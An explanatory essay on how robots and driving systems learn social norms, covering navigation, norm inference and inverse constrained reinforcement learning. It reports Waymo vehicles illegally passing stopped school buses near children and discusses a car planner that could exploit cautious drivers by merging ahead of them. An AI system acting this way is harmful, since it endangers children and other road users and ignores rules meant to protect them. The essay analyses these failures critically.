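Two people who meet head-on can pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot that would choose the side people expect. They argued that specifying how people walk is hard, because it varies from person to person and even from one walk to the next, but that specifying what a robot should not do is straightforward. Two years later, Shah made a similar distinction for AI in general.

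Simulated agents learned from a reward for reaching a goal quickly and a penalty for collisions. The training assumed that every agent followed the same policy, so the model included mutual adjustment from the start. The agents developed conventions without any norm in the reward, but these differed from human conventions. In tests with two agents, they kept right in 90% of passes but also tended to overtake on the right, whereas people in a keep-right country overtake on the left.

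The team then added a second term to the reward:

R = R_collision + R_norm

R_norm subtracts a fixed amount whenever another agent is in a forbidden region. For passing, the penalty applies when an oncoming agent is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right. Other regions cover crossing and overtaking. The boundaries can be rough because the penalty only has to make agents prefer one of two routes that are about equally fast. After training, agents followed the right-handed rule in 98% of passes, 85% of crossings and 83% of overtakings. The average delay, compared with a straight walk to the goal, rose from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds.

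Compliance was lower in tests with four agents, at 88%, 71% and 70%. Chen and colleagues explain that the agents weigh the norm against travel time, as the care robot did when its penalty for a violation was only 3.

The team also tested the right-handed policy on a vehicle moving at walking pace through a university building, among students and tourists who were not part of the study. It completed ten runs without intervention from the safety driver walking behind it, while an average of ten people a minute came within 2 metres. The team did not test a version without the norm among the same pedestrians, so it could not tell from these runs whether anyone minded which side the robot took.

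The researchers already knew that North Americans keep right, so they wrote the rule as a few inequalities instead of inferring it. Agents trained without the rule often overtook on the other side, so it did constrain their behaviour. But the agents avoided collisions by anticipating each other's movements, and the norm only determined which of two safe routes they took. Writing down such a simple rule was easier than modelling the pedestrians' behaviour. That advantage shrinks when designers don't know the rule or can't express it as a region on the floor.

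### Planning with another driver's reaction

A self-driving car that treats other cars as moving obstacles has a milder form of the freezing problem. It predicts where they will go and keeps out of their way, so in dense traffic it may wait a long time for a gap that a human driver would have made. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the car should account for its own effect on other drivers when it plans.

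They modelled the human driver as someone who plans well for a reward of their own. That reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and of both cars' actions, and the researchers learned the weights from driving data with inverse reinforcement learning. If x is the current state, u_R a sequence of actions by the robot car and u_H a sequence by the human, the plan comes from two nested steps:

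u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The first line predicts the human's best response to any plan the car might adopt. The second picks the plan that scores highest for the car given that response. The car carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again. A later article on this work, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this as a game with a leader and a follower. The car has much the same influence as in the model that Trautman rejected, but here the human acts in their own interest and so will not always yield.

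The optimisation produced manoeuvres that look like ordinary assertive or polite driving. Sadigh and colleagues show the car merging ahead of a human driver because it predicts the human will brake. At a four-way stop, it backs up a little because it predicts the human will then go first. In other demonstrations, it gets a driver to speed up or change lane.

Suppose that merging in front of another driver saves the car three seconds and delays her by two. If R_R counts only the car's own progress and the risk of a crash, it leaves out her delay, and her braking matters only because it opens a gap. The car will therefore merge whenever it predicts that she will brake, most readily in front of cautious drivers. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the 2018 journal version, also describes active information gathering, in which the car estimates a driver's style by acting and watching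 the response. A car with a selfish objective could use this to find out which drivers give way easily and take advantage of them. The learned weights include an estimate of how much she dislikes braking, but the car has no reason to spare her the braking unless its designers give it one.

They could add her reward, multiplied by some weight, to the car's. At a weight of 1, merging is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the car still merges. At a weight of 2, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the car waits. The car then pushes in less often, but it still does so whenever it gains enough. They could instead penalize the car for taking someone else's place, however little that person loses.

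The two remedies differ because drivers brake both for a car that has the right of way and for one that cuts in. They may brake equally hard each time, but they resent only the second car. A model that predicts braking perfectly may therefore predict the same braking for both. A rule against ever influencing other drivers would be too strict. People nudge their way into lanes all the time, and the later article gives this as its example of normal interaction. A car that never did this could hold up everybody behind it. The objective has to distinguish the nudges that other drivers accept from those they don't, and the nested optimisation has no term for that.

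### Crowds and streets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call the work on crowds *socially aware navigation* or *social navigation*. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, covers methods based on deep reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues' robot also uses. It describes the aim as planning interactions with people proactively and moving in a human-like way, so that people nearby are comfortable and safe. A robot that moves like a person will usually respect norms in a corridor, but it may not on a road, because human drivers break rules.

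Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, already runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By July 2025 its system had driven over 100 million miles, and by October it was adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety.

Freezing still happens at this scale, though for other reasons. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked other cars when a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. A car can also stop following an instruction when it loses sight of the person who gave it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash in May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic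 by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but then passing traffic hid the officer, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Approaching drivers must stop and wait until it finishes. State law sets this rule, almost every driver learns it, and it protects children who may run across the road.

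On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It halted, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the far side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The agency judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

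*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email sent on 24 November from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cited a letter in which the school district of Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. According to The Robot Report, a student was still in the road in one of the incidents, and five happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. NHTSA then sent Waymo a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking when a Waymo may pass a stopped school bus, what part remote staff play in that decision, and whether Waymo believed its approach complied with the law.

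Waymo explained the fault in a recall report dated 10 December, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software would sometimes classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

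The car was obeying its rule about school buses when a bad prediction triggered a competing rule. Waymo's report doesn't describe the arithmetic inside the software, but a simple sum of penalties would fail in the same way. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for leaving a stopped school bus too early and 15 for holding up a priority vehicle. If the car estimates a 10% chance that it is in the way, staying has an expected penalty of 1.5 points, so it stays. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 80%, the expected penalty for staying rises to 12 and the car drives off, even though the school bus rule and its penalty haven't changed. A penalty for breaking a rule constrains an agent only as long as no prediction makes some other expected penalty larger.

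According to the report, the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of a vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. In the example, this amounts to taking the school bus rule out of the sum, so that no estimate of the bus's intentions can outweigh it. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November and counted 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

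The incidents continued on the morning of 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin met a school bus loading children on a road with two lanes each way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations it cannot enforce, reconstructs the scene from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

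This failure differs from the one in the recall report because the car stopped correctly and sent a sensible question to a human assistant in Michigan, who gave the wrong answer. It would be premature to blame the assistant alone, since the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause and the software let a one-word answer override what the car's cameras could see.

Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin district had counted 23 violations by late January, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May. The NTSB took up another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* school bus. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a second inquiry, this time into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo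 said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the company finished installing the remedy. The reordered priorities may have fixed the fault that Waymo identified, but evidently not every fault that could lead its cars to pass a school bus.

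### What drivers do, what people enforce and what the law says

Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin that January morning, and people were driving five of them. One scene is weak evidence of how often drivers in Austin pass school buses, especially when investigators chose it because a violation had occurred. But it shows how a car could go wrong by copying the traffic around it, just as a care robot would by copying the residents' lapses.

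Traffic can also mislead a car whose software includes the right rule but is uncertain whether it applies. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB's account gives the order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other. If Reuters is right, the software treated other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the bus. That is reasonable in principle, because cars passing a bus suggest that its lights may be off.

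How much the car can infer from drivers passing the bus depends on how often drivers break the rule. Suppose the car starts out 90% sure that the bus's signals are on, and that 95% of drivers would pass a bus whose signals are off. If only 10% of drivers pass a bus with its signals on, then three passing cars, taken as independent evidence, cut the car's confidence to about 1%. If half do, its confidence falls only to 57%. A car that overestimates how well people obey the law will therefore conclude too readily from their violations that the law doesn't apply. Drivers also aren't independent, since one who sees another pass may follow.

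The rule is strongly enforced, but the enforcement may not be visible on the road. Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass, and the school district reports them to the police. The district also wrote to Waymo, threatened legal action and supplied evidence to federal regulators. School officials press harder for the rule than other drivers do. A driver who passes a bus may notice no reaction, because the camera is silent and the citation comes later. A robot that tried to learn the rule by watching for sanctions in the street could see five people break it without any visible penalty, so it would also need the citation records.

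Following the written law takes the least inference. Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its signals and to remain stopped, and an engineer can program a car to do that without observing any drivers. For school buses this is also the right answer, since law and enforcement agree and only some drivers' habits differ. In other situations, the law can be a worse guide than common practice. A car that never crosses a solid line might stay stuck behind a broken-down lorry, while human drivers go round it and police officers let them. A designer therefore can't rank the law above practice everywhere. The car needs to identify the breaches people tolerate, and it can't learn this from a record of how they drive unless the record also includes how others respond.

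Waymo's defence also uses human drivers' practice as a benchmark. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. If that is true, replacing human drivers with Waymos would make children safer on average, which is a serious argument for keeping the cars on the road. But it doesn't permit a Waymo to pass a bus with its stop arm out, just as a careful driver isn't allowed to pass one just because her neighbours do it more often.

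The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away during school journeys until they obeyed the rule, and Waymo declined. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to keep operating when it has documented proof that its software breaks road rules that would get a human driver a ticket. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead of withdrawing them or running them as before.

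## Telling a shared constraint from private preferences

Unlike Texas's school bus rule, the care home's television rule is unwritten, so a robot can learn it only from what people do and how others react. But behaviour often has more than one explanation. Someone who walks round a lawn instead of across it may be obeying a rule, or she may just dislike walking on grass.

Watching many people can show whether they share a constraint or have private preferences, which is rarely clear from watching one person. Suppose the lawn fills a college courtyard, with a library, a canteen and a bus stop around it. The people who pass are going to different places and presumably feel differently about grass. If they all walk round the lawn, they probably share a reason, since it would be odd if they all happened to dislike walking on grass.

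### Counting people who walk round

Suppose that without a norm each person cuts across the lawn with probability 0.7, and that with one each person does so with probability 0.05. Few lawns have such a norm, so an observer starts by giving it a probability of 0.01. After n people have walked round, Bayes' rule gives

P(norm | n people walk round) = 0.01 · 0.95ⁿ / (0.01 · 0.95ⁿ + 0.99 · 0.3ⁿ)

One person walking round raises the probability of the norm to about 3%. Each further person who does so multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. After four people have walked round, the norm is about as likely as not, and after ten its probability is about 99.9%. A person who cuts across divides the odds by 14. If nine people walk round and one cuts across, the probability is still about 96%.

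Multiplying the odds like this assumes that if the observer already knew whether the norm exists, learning one person's choice wouldn't help predict the next person's. If nine people copy the first without thinking, the observer has seen only one decision, and the probability should stay near 3%.

Rain breaks the assumption in another way. Suppose that the lawn is wet and that everyone walks round with probability 0.95, norm or no norm, to keep their shoes dry. Both explanations now predict the same behaviour, so the probability of the norm stays at 1% whether ten people walk round or a thousand. Now suppose an observer can't tell whether the grass is wet and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. Seeing ten people walk round practically rules out a dry lawn with no norm, but a wet lawn with no norm remains about twenty times as likely as a norm. The probability of the norm therefore rises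 to about 5% and stays there however many more people walk round.

An agent that only has to predict the eleventh person doesn't need to know whether people avoid the grass because it is wet or because a rule forbids crossing it, since she will probably walk round in either case. The reason matters when the agent chooses its own route. A delivery robot with waterproof wheels has no reason of its own to avoid wet grass, but it shouldn't cross if there is a rule against it.

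To tell the explanations apart, the observer needs a situation where they predict different behaviour, such as a dry day. If four people walk round on the next dry day, the probability of a rule rises from 5% to about 84%. Wet shoes also matter little to a student who is late for an exam, so if she still goes round, a rule becomes more likely. If she cuts across, the observer learns less, because many rules allow for emergencies and people also break rules when they are desperate. A rebuke from a passer-by is more direct evidence of a rule. None of this is conclusive, because everyone may have a private reason that the observer hasn't thought of, such as fresh fertiliser on the grass. The learner in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations made this kind of error, sometimes inferring a ban on situations that the other agents avoided for unrelated reasons.

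### How people infer norms

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) imagine a visitor to a cafeteria abroad who sees one diner carry a tray to the far end of the room, another leave without doing so, and then a third scold the second. They propose that people understand norms as constraints that apply to everyone in a setting, and desires as belonging to individuals. What one diner does is therefore evidence about the norm for all of them, but not about what the others want.

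Tan and Ong's model has two people, an actor who can comply with a possible norm and a judge who can object if the actor does not. Each has a desire about the outcome. Tan and Ong compared three versions of the model, which differ in how the norm affects what people want and do, and two simpler versions that leave out either norms or desires.

Tan and Ong tested the models on two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street and Darcy sees it. Casey and Darcy can object or keep quiet. The participants were 200 Americans recruited online, and each read both stories. For each story, some participants rated how likely the norm and the desires were to begin with, and how likely each action would be with or without them. Tan and Ong used these ratings to set the models'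 probabilities. About 50 other participants rated the norm and the desires given what the characters did. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and the models' predictions.

| Model | Assumption | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Norms and desires affect actions separately | 0.974 | 0.887 |
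| Desire mediation | Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | Norms play no part | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | Desires play no part | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, which narrowly had the highest average of the three complete models (0.939, against 0.931 and 0.905). Other ratings also support it. Participants thought that a norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return the tray, and more likely to return it whether or not Bailey wanted to.

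The tray story is weak evidence that people reason about norms at all, since the model without norms did as well as the fully connected one. Tan and Ong call the results for this story hard to interpret and suggest that participants' ideas about norms varied too much. The litter story is better evidence, because its correlation drops from 0.934 to 0.772 without norms in the model.

In both stories, participants thought the norm less likely after the actor broke it and more likely again if the bystander objected, so they were combining evidence from two people. But with only two people in each story, the experiment doesn't show how much more convincing ten would be than one. The norms were also familiar, and many participants were sure of them before anybody had acted, which left little room for compliance to raise their ratings. A high correlation shows only that a model matches people's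 judgements. If people infer a rule against walking on a lawn when others avoid it only because it is wet, a model that fits their judgements perfectly will make the same mistake.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

The counterpart in machine learning is *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, which means working out from someone's behaviour which limits they observe while they pursue a reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward as given and look for the constraints that best explain why people did not do the most rewarding thing. In their model, the probability of a path ξ under a set of constraints C is

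P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ breaks no constraint, and 0 otherwise

R(ξ) is the total reward of path ξ, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all permitted paths. A new constraint removes some paths and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint therefore removes the most probability without removing any path that somebody took.

In the courtyard, suppose the reward favours short walks and the paths across the lawn have 70% of the probability. Forbidding the lawn multiplies the probability of every other path by 1/0.3. If ten people all walk round, the constraint makes their paths about 170,000 times as likely. The calculation is almost the same as in the count above, but the 5% chance of a violation has become zero, so a single person who cuts across rules out the constraint. Scobee and Sastry require demonstrations without violations and leave relaxing this requirement to future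 work. People do break norms, so a robot in the care home could never learn the television rule this way if one forgetful resident walked past the set.

The method also tends to forbid too much. Suppose that a gravel path behind the canteen has 2% of the probability left after the lawn is forbidden, and that none of the ten people takes it. Forbidding the path multiplies the probability of each observed walk by 1/0.98. Forbidding something that nobody did never makes the observations less likely, so an unrestricted learner would forbid everything it had not seen. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that most raises the probability of the observed walks, and stop when the improvement falls below a threshold. On the logarithmic scale they use, forbidding the lawn gains about 1.2 and forbidding the gravel path about 0.02. With the threshold of 0.1 from their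 examples, the method would forbid the lawn but not the path.

They first learned the reward from people walking across the empty space, then tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and added three constraints that did not exist.

The method does not distinguish norms from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Both appear as constraints. A robot car with a better engine could ignore the limit on acceleration but not the one on speed. However, it could not determine from the inferred constraints which one it could ignore.

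The method also avoids the problem of private preferences by assuming they are already known. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, so these algorithms generally assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the rest. In the courtyard, that means specifying in advance that people want the shortest route. If they also want to keep their shoes dry, the learner will wrongly infer a rule from their detour.

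### Why several tasks help

Showing a learner people doing different things under the same constraint is a more reliable way to stop it from forbidding everything it hasn't seen. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proposed learning a constraint that several tasks share, such as avoiding the scene of an accident wherever the car is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) developed a general algorithm for this, using the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

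For each task, the algorithm trains a policy that collects as much reward as the current constraint allows. It then chooses a new constraint that penalises these policies as much as possible compared with the demonstrations, and repeats both steps. If a robot has only seen someone make toast, it may learn a ban on opening the dishwasher, because the demonstrator never opened it. Once the robot has also seen someone open the dishwasher to clear up after dinner, that ban would penalise a demonstration, but a ban on breaking plates would still fit both tasks.

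Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer their locations from demonstrations of ten routes. When trained on one route, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten routes. Training a separate model on each route and combining the results didn't work either. A single model trained on all ten routes together recovered most of the maze.

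Identifying a constraint exactly takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a courtyard divided into 100 squares with four possible moves in each. They also prove a weaker guarantee that the learner will be about as safe as the experts on average if new tasks resemble the old ones. The number of tasks this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The weaker guarantee is often enough, because a robot that never has a reason to go behind the canteen does not need to learn whether it is allowed there.

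Watching one person do many tasks cannot show whether other people follow the same constraint, however. Suppose the learner watches a woman walk to the library, the canteen and the bus stop, and she goes round the lawn each time. The learner infers that crossing the lawn is forbidden, but she may be avoiding it because she has hay fever. To rule out a personal dislike, the learner has to watch other people. To rule out a dislike they all share, such as a dislike of wet grass, it also has to see whether they avoid the lawn on a dry day, or see someone rebuked for crossing it.

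### When constraints and rewards can be told apart

A learned constraint may not differ mathematically from a learned reward. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that for some broad classes of constraint, including penalties that the learner can scale up freely, inverse constrained reinforcement learning is equivalent to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The learner can then learn a single penalty that combines the constraint with how strongly to enforce it, instead of learning the two separately. In the paper's experiments, this simpler approach performed as well as or better than earlier methods.

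The difference shows up when circumstances change. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning an explicit constraint with learning a correction to the reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. In the paper's guarantees, learning the correction takes fewer samples by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. With γ at 0.9, the factor is 100. But a change in the rewards or in how the environment works can cancel the correction, just as a new prediction could outweigh the school bus penalty.

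An explicit constraint that allows no violations avoids this weakness but makes no exceptions for emergencies. A robot that has inferred a ban from everyday behaviour has no evidence about emergencies, so neither form gives it a good reason for how it acts in one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) showed in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the learner places no restrictions on what the reward can be, the reward it learns may not transfer to slightly different dynamics and arbitrary new constraints.

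Even an explicit constraint may not be the one that people were observing. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who avoids trees. A safe driver never hits a tree and never makes hitting one inevitable, for example by heading towards it too fast to stop. Safe demonstrations contain neither situation, so a learner can't tell which one the constraint is meant to exclude. Qadri and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the learned constraint forbids both. In simulations with about 200 routes round a circular obstacle, the forbidden region was larger when the demonstrating vehicle was less agile. More routes would not remove the excess, because no safe route enters it. In the courtyard, a robot that learned from cyclists might keep well back from the edge of the lawn even though it could stop at once.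 Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from demonstrators with different abilities and forbidding only what all of them avoid.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) is the machine-learning work closest to the lawn example. It tries to infer shared constraints and private preferences together. Simulated walkers cross a small grid of grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Some prefer grass and others prefer rocks, but none may enter the water. The learner receives 20 unlabelled paths, ten from each type of walker. It estimates which type produced each path, updates its estimate of each type's preferences, and marks unvisited squares as forbidden when doing so makes the paths sufficiently more likely. It then repeats these steps.

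The learner found the water and recovered each type's main preference. Its mean squared error in identifying the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone wants the same thing. But separating the preferences seems to account for little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues ran their method with one preference type for everyone, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 runs, compared with 0.0233 with two types. That difference is small relative to the variation between runs.

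The method still forbade some harmless squares that nobody had visited. Shah and colleagues also warn that if the threshold for adding a constraint is too low, the learner will forbid squares that people merely dislike. Their experiment couldn't test whether this happens with a dislike everybody shares, because both types of walker disliked water and were also unable to enter it. A better test would add mud, which both types dislike but may cross, and check whether the learner allows crossing it.

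## Learning rules by assuming that everyone shares them

An algorithm that infers constraints usually learns from a batch of demonstrations before it has to act, but a care robot on its first day would have to learn the house rules while it works, by watching people do their own jobs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated a similar situation by putting a newcomer among agents that already followed a set of norms. They tested whether it could learn the norms by observation and then follow them. Nobody told the newcomer the rules or punished it for breaking them.

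### Rules for an orchard

The simulation runs in Melting Pot, DeepMind's software for experiments with groups of agents. The agents share an area with apple orchards and a river. An agent gains 1 point for eating an apple and loses 0.01 points for every action. Apples grow back faster when other apples surround them and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so stripping an orchard or neglecting the river leaves fewer apples for everyone later. Coloured ground marks each agent's territory but doesn't physically keep the others out. Each agent also looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply only to one of these roles.

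Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this a *norm-augmented Markov game*. It is a Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about which norms the group follows, and a violation cost for each norm. As in the care home example, a norm ν returns 1 if an agent's history, h, violates it and 0 if not. Agent i maximises its reward minus the expected violation costs:

R′_i = R_i − Σ_ν P_i(ν) · C_i(ν) · ν(h)

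where R_i is its ordinary reward, C_i(ν) is the violation cost and P_i(ν) is the probability it currently gives to norm ν. (The paper sums over sets of norms, which gives the same result.) In the orchard, violating a prohibition costs 1 point. An agent that is 40% sure it may not take its neighbour's apples would therefore subtract 0.4 from the value of taking one, and would still gain about 0.6. Once it is certain, the expected penalty cancels the whole value of the apple.

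A *prohibition* forbids an effect at all times. For example, no agent may move onto a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An *obligation* has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner has to clean it within 20 steps. An observer can tell from the latest move alone whether an agent has broken a prohibition. To tell whether the cleaner has missed its deadline, the observer needs a record of the past 20 steps, so norms are functions of histories rather than of single actions.

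Planning under obligations is difficult because an agent would have to allow for every duty that might arise later. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify the problem by having the agent switch between two ways of planning. While no obligation is active, the agent plans to collect apples, taking into account the penalty for violating prohibitions but ignoring obligations. When the river becomes more than 30% dirty, a cleaner instead looks for the most efficient way to clean it without violating prohibitions. If several obligations are active, the agent handles them in the order they arose. With this simplification, the agent doesn't plan ahead for obligations, so a cleaner whose river is 29% dirty will still leave for a distant orchard if the apples there are better.

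The agent is also rarely certain which norms hold, and averaging over all the possibilities would take too long. It can use a threshold, complying fully with any norm it considers at least 95% likely and ignoring the rest. Or it can draw a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follow them for 10 or 15 steps and then draw again. An agent that is 40% sure of a norm never follows it with the first method but follows it about 40% of the time with the second.

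### What the newcomer assumes about the others

The newcomer gives each candidate norm a probability of 5% at the start. After each step it updates that probability with Bayes' rule:

P(ν | others' actions) ∝ π(others' actions | ν) · P(ν)

Here π is the probability that the others would have acted as they did if ν were the only norm. To calculate it, the newcomer works out the value Q of each action to an agent that subtracts a penalty for violating ν. It assumes that agents choose each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so they usually choose well, but not always.

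Suppose a farmer can take a neighbour's apple or leave it. Without a norm, taking it is worth about 1 and leaving it 0, so the farmer would leave it about 27% of the time. With a norm against taking it, both options are worth about 0, so the farmer would leave it half the time. Each apple left alone multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.9, and ten of them raise the newcomer's belief in the norm from 5% to 96%. Each apple taken lowers the odds by about a third. The newcomer can therefore learn a norm that people sometimes break, which Scobee and Sastry's method could not do.

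This calculation leaves out the fact that the farmer's actions depend on the farmer's own beliefs about the norms, which may differ from the cleaner's. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer considers 68 candidate norms. To predict three other agents properly, it would have to estimate how confident each of them is in each candidate norm. That makes 204 estimates, which still leave out what the farmer thinks the cleaner believes. The newcomer avoids this by assuming that the same norms apply to everyone and that everyone else already knows them. Anything the three do then counts as evidence about a single list of norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this assumption *shared normativity* and acknowledge that it may be false, since the others may be uncertain too.

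Assuming that everyone shares the same norms saves a lot of work, but it still leaves 2⁶⁸ possible combinations of the candidate norms. The method is feasible only because the newcomer also updates the probability of each norm separately, as if the other 67 did not exist, so it has only 68 probabilities to track. Updating them separately also means that the newcomer can't notice when one norm already explains the behaviour that seems to support another.

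Even then, the newcomer needs a model of how the others plan, because it can recognise that the farmer is holding back only if it knows what an agent without norms would do. This is easy in the orchard, where every agent earns the same point for an apple, and the newcomer sees everything that happens and has a reasonably accurate model of the environment. It would be harder in a care home, where one resident may leave the biscuits alone because they belong to somebody else and another because of diabetes. The experiment therefore shows how quickly an agent can infer norms once it has a model of the people who follow them, but it can't show that norms are easier to infer than such a model.

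### Results after 300 steps

In the main experiment, a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian were certain of five norms from the start. The newcomer, a second egalitarian, used the 95% threshold. Each condition had 13 episodes of 300 steps.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, while learners that have no model of their environment and adjust their habits by trial and error have needed millions. But the newcomer started with far more knowledge. Its list of candidates contained all five norms, and it could never have learned one that wasn't on the list. It also needed much more computation at each step, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out, because it had to plan on the others' behalf under the candidate norms.

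The newcomer also learned many norms that nobody was following. *Recall* is the share of the real norms that it learned, and *precision* is the share of the norms it learned that were real. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on these averages.

| Step | Recall | Precision | Norms learned | Of these, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 7 | 3 |
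| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 12 | 4 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 13 | 4 |

Between steps 75 and 300, the newcomer learned roughly three more real norms and roughly seven more false ones. When the others followed only one norm, the newcomer's final recall was 0.57 and its precision was 0.06, so it had learned around nine false norms and often missed the real one.

The newcomer usually failed to learn one real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. Its confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer has to chase a cleaner who keeps moving, and it often fails. The newcomer tended to conclude that the obligation didn't exist, when it was only hard to meet. In principle the update could count the chase as evidence of the obligation, because the farmer is more likely to chase the cleaner if the obligation exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that better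 learners should distinguish between failing to comply with a norm and not having one.

### Norms that nobody was following

Some of the false norms were redundant but harmless. A rule that cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty implies the same rule at 40%, and the list contained both. Seeing a cleaner at work in a river that is 42% dirty supports both versions. A learner that considered whole sets of norms would notice that the 30% version is enough, but the newcomer can't consider whole sets, so it believes both. The cleaning rule for cleaners has six weaker versions on the list, and the ban on taking apples from someone else's territory has eight. An agent that follows the strong version of a rule loses nothing by also believing the weaker ones, so the precision of 0.32 overstates how mistaken the newcomer was. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found these errors by inspecting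 the runs and did not count how often they occurred.

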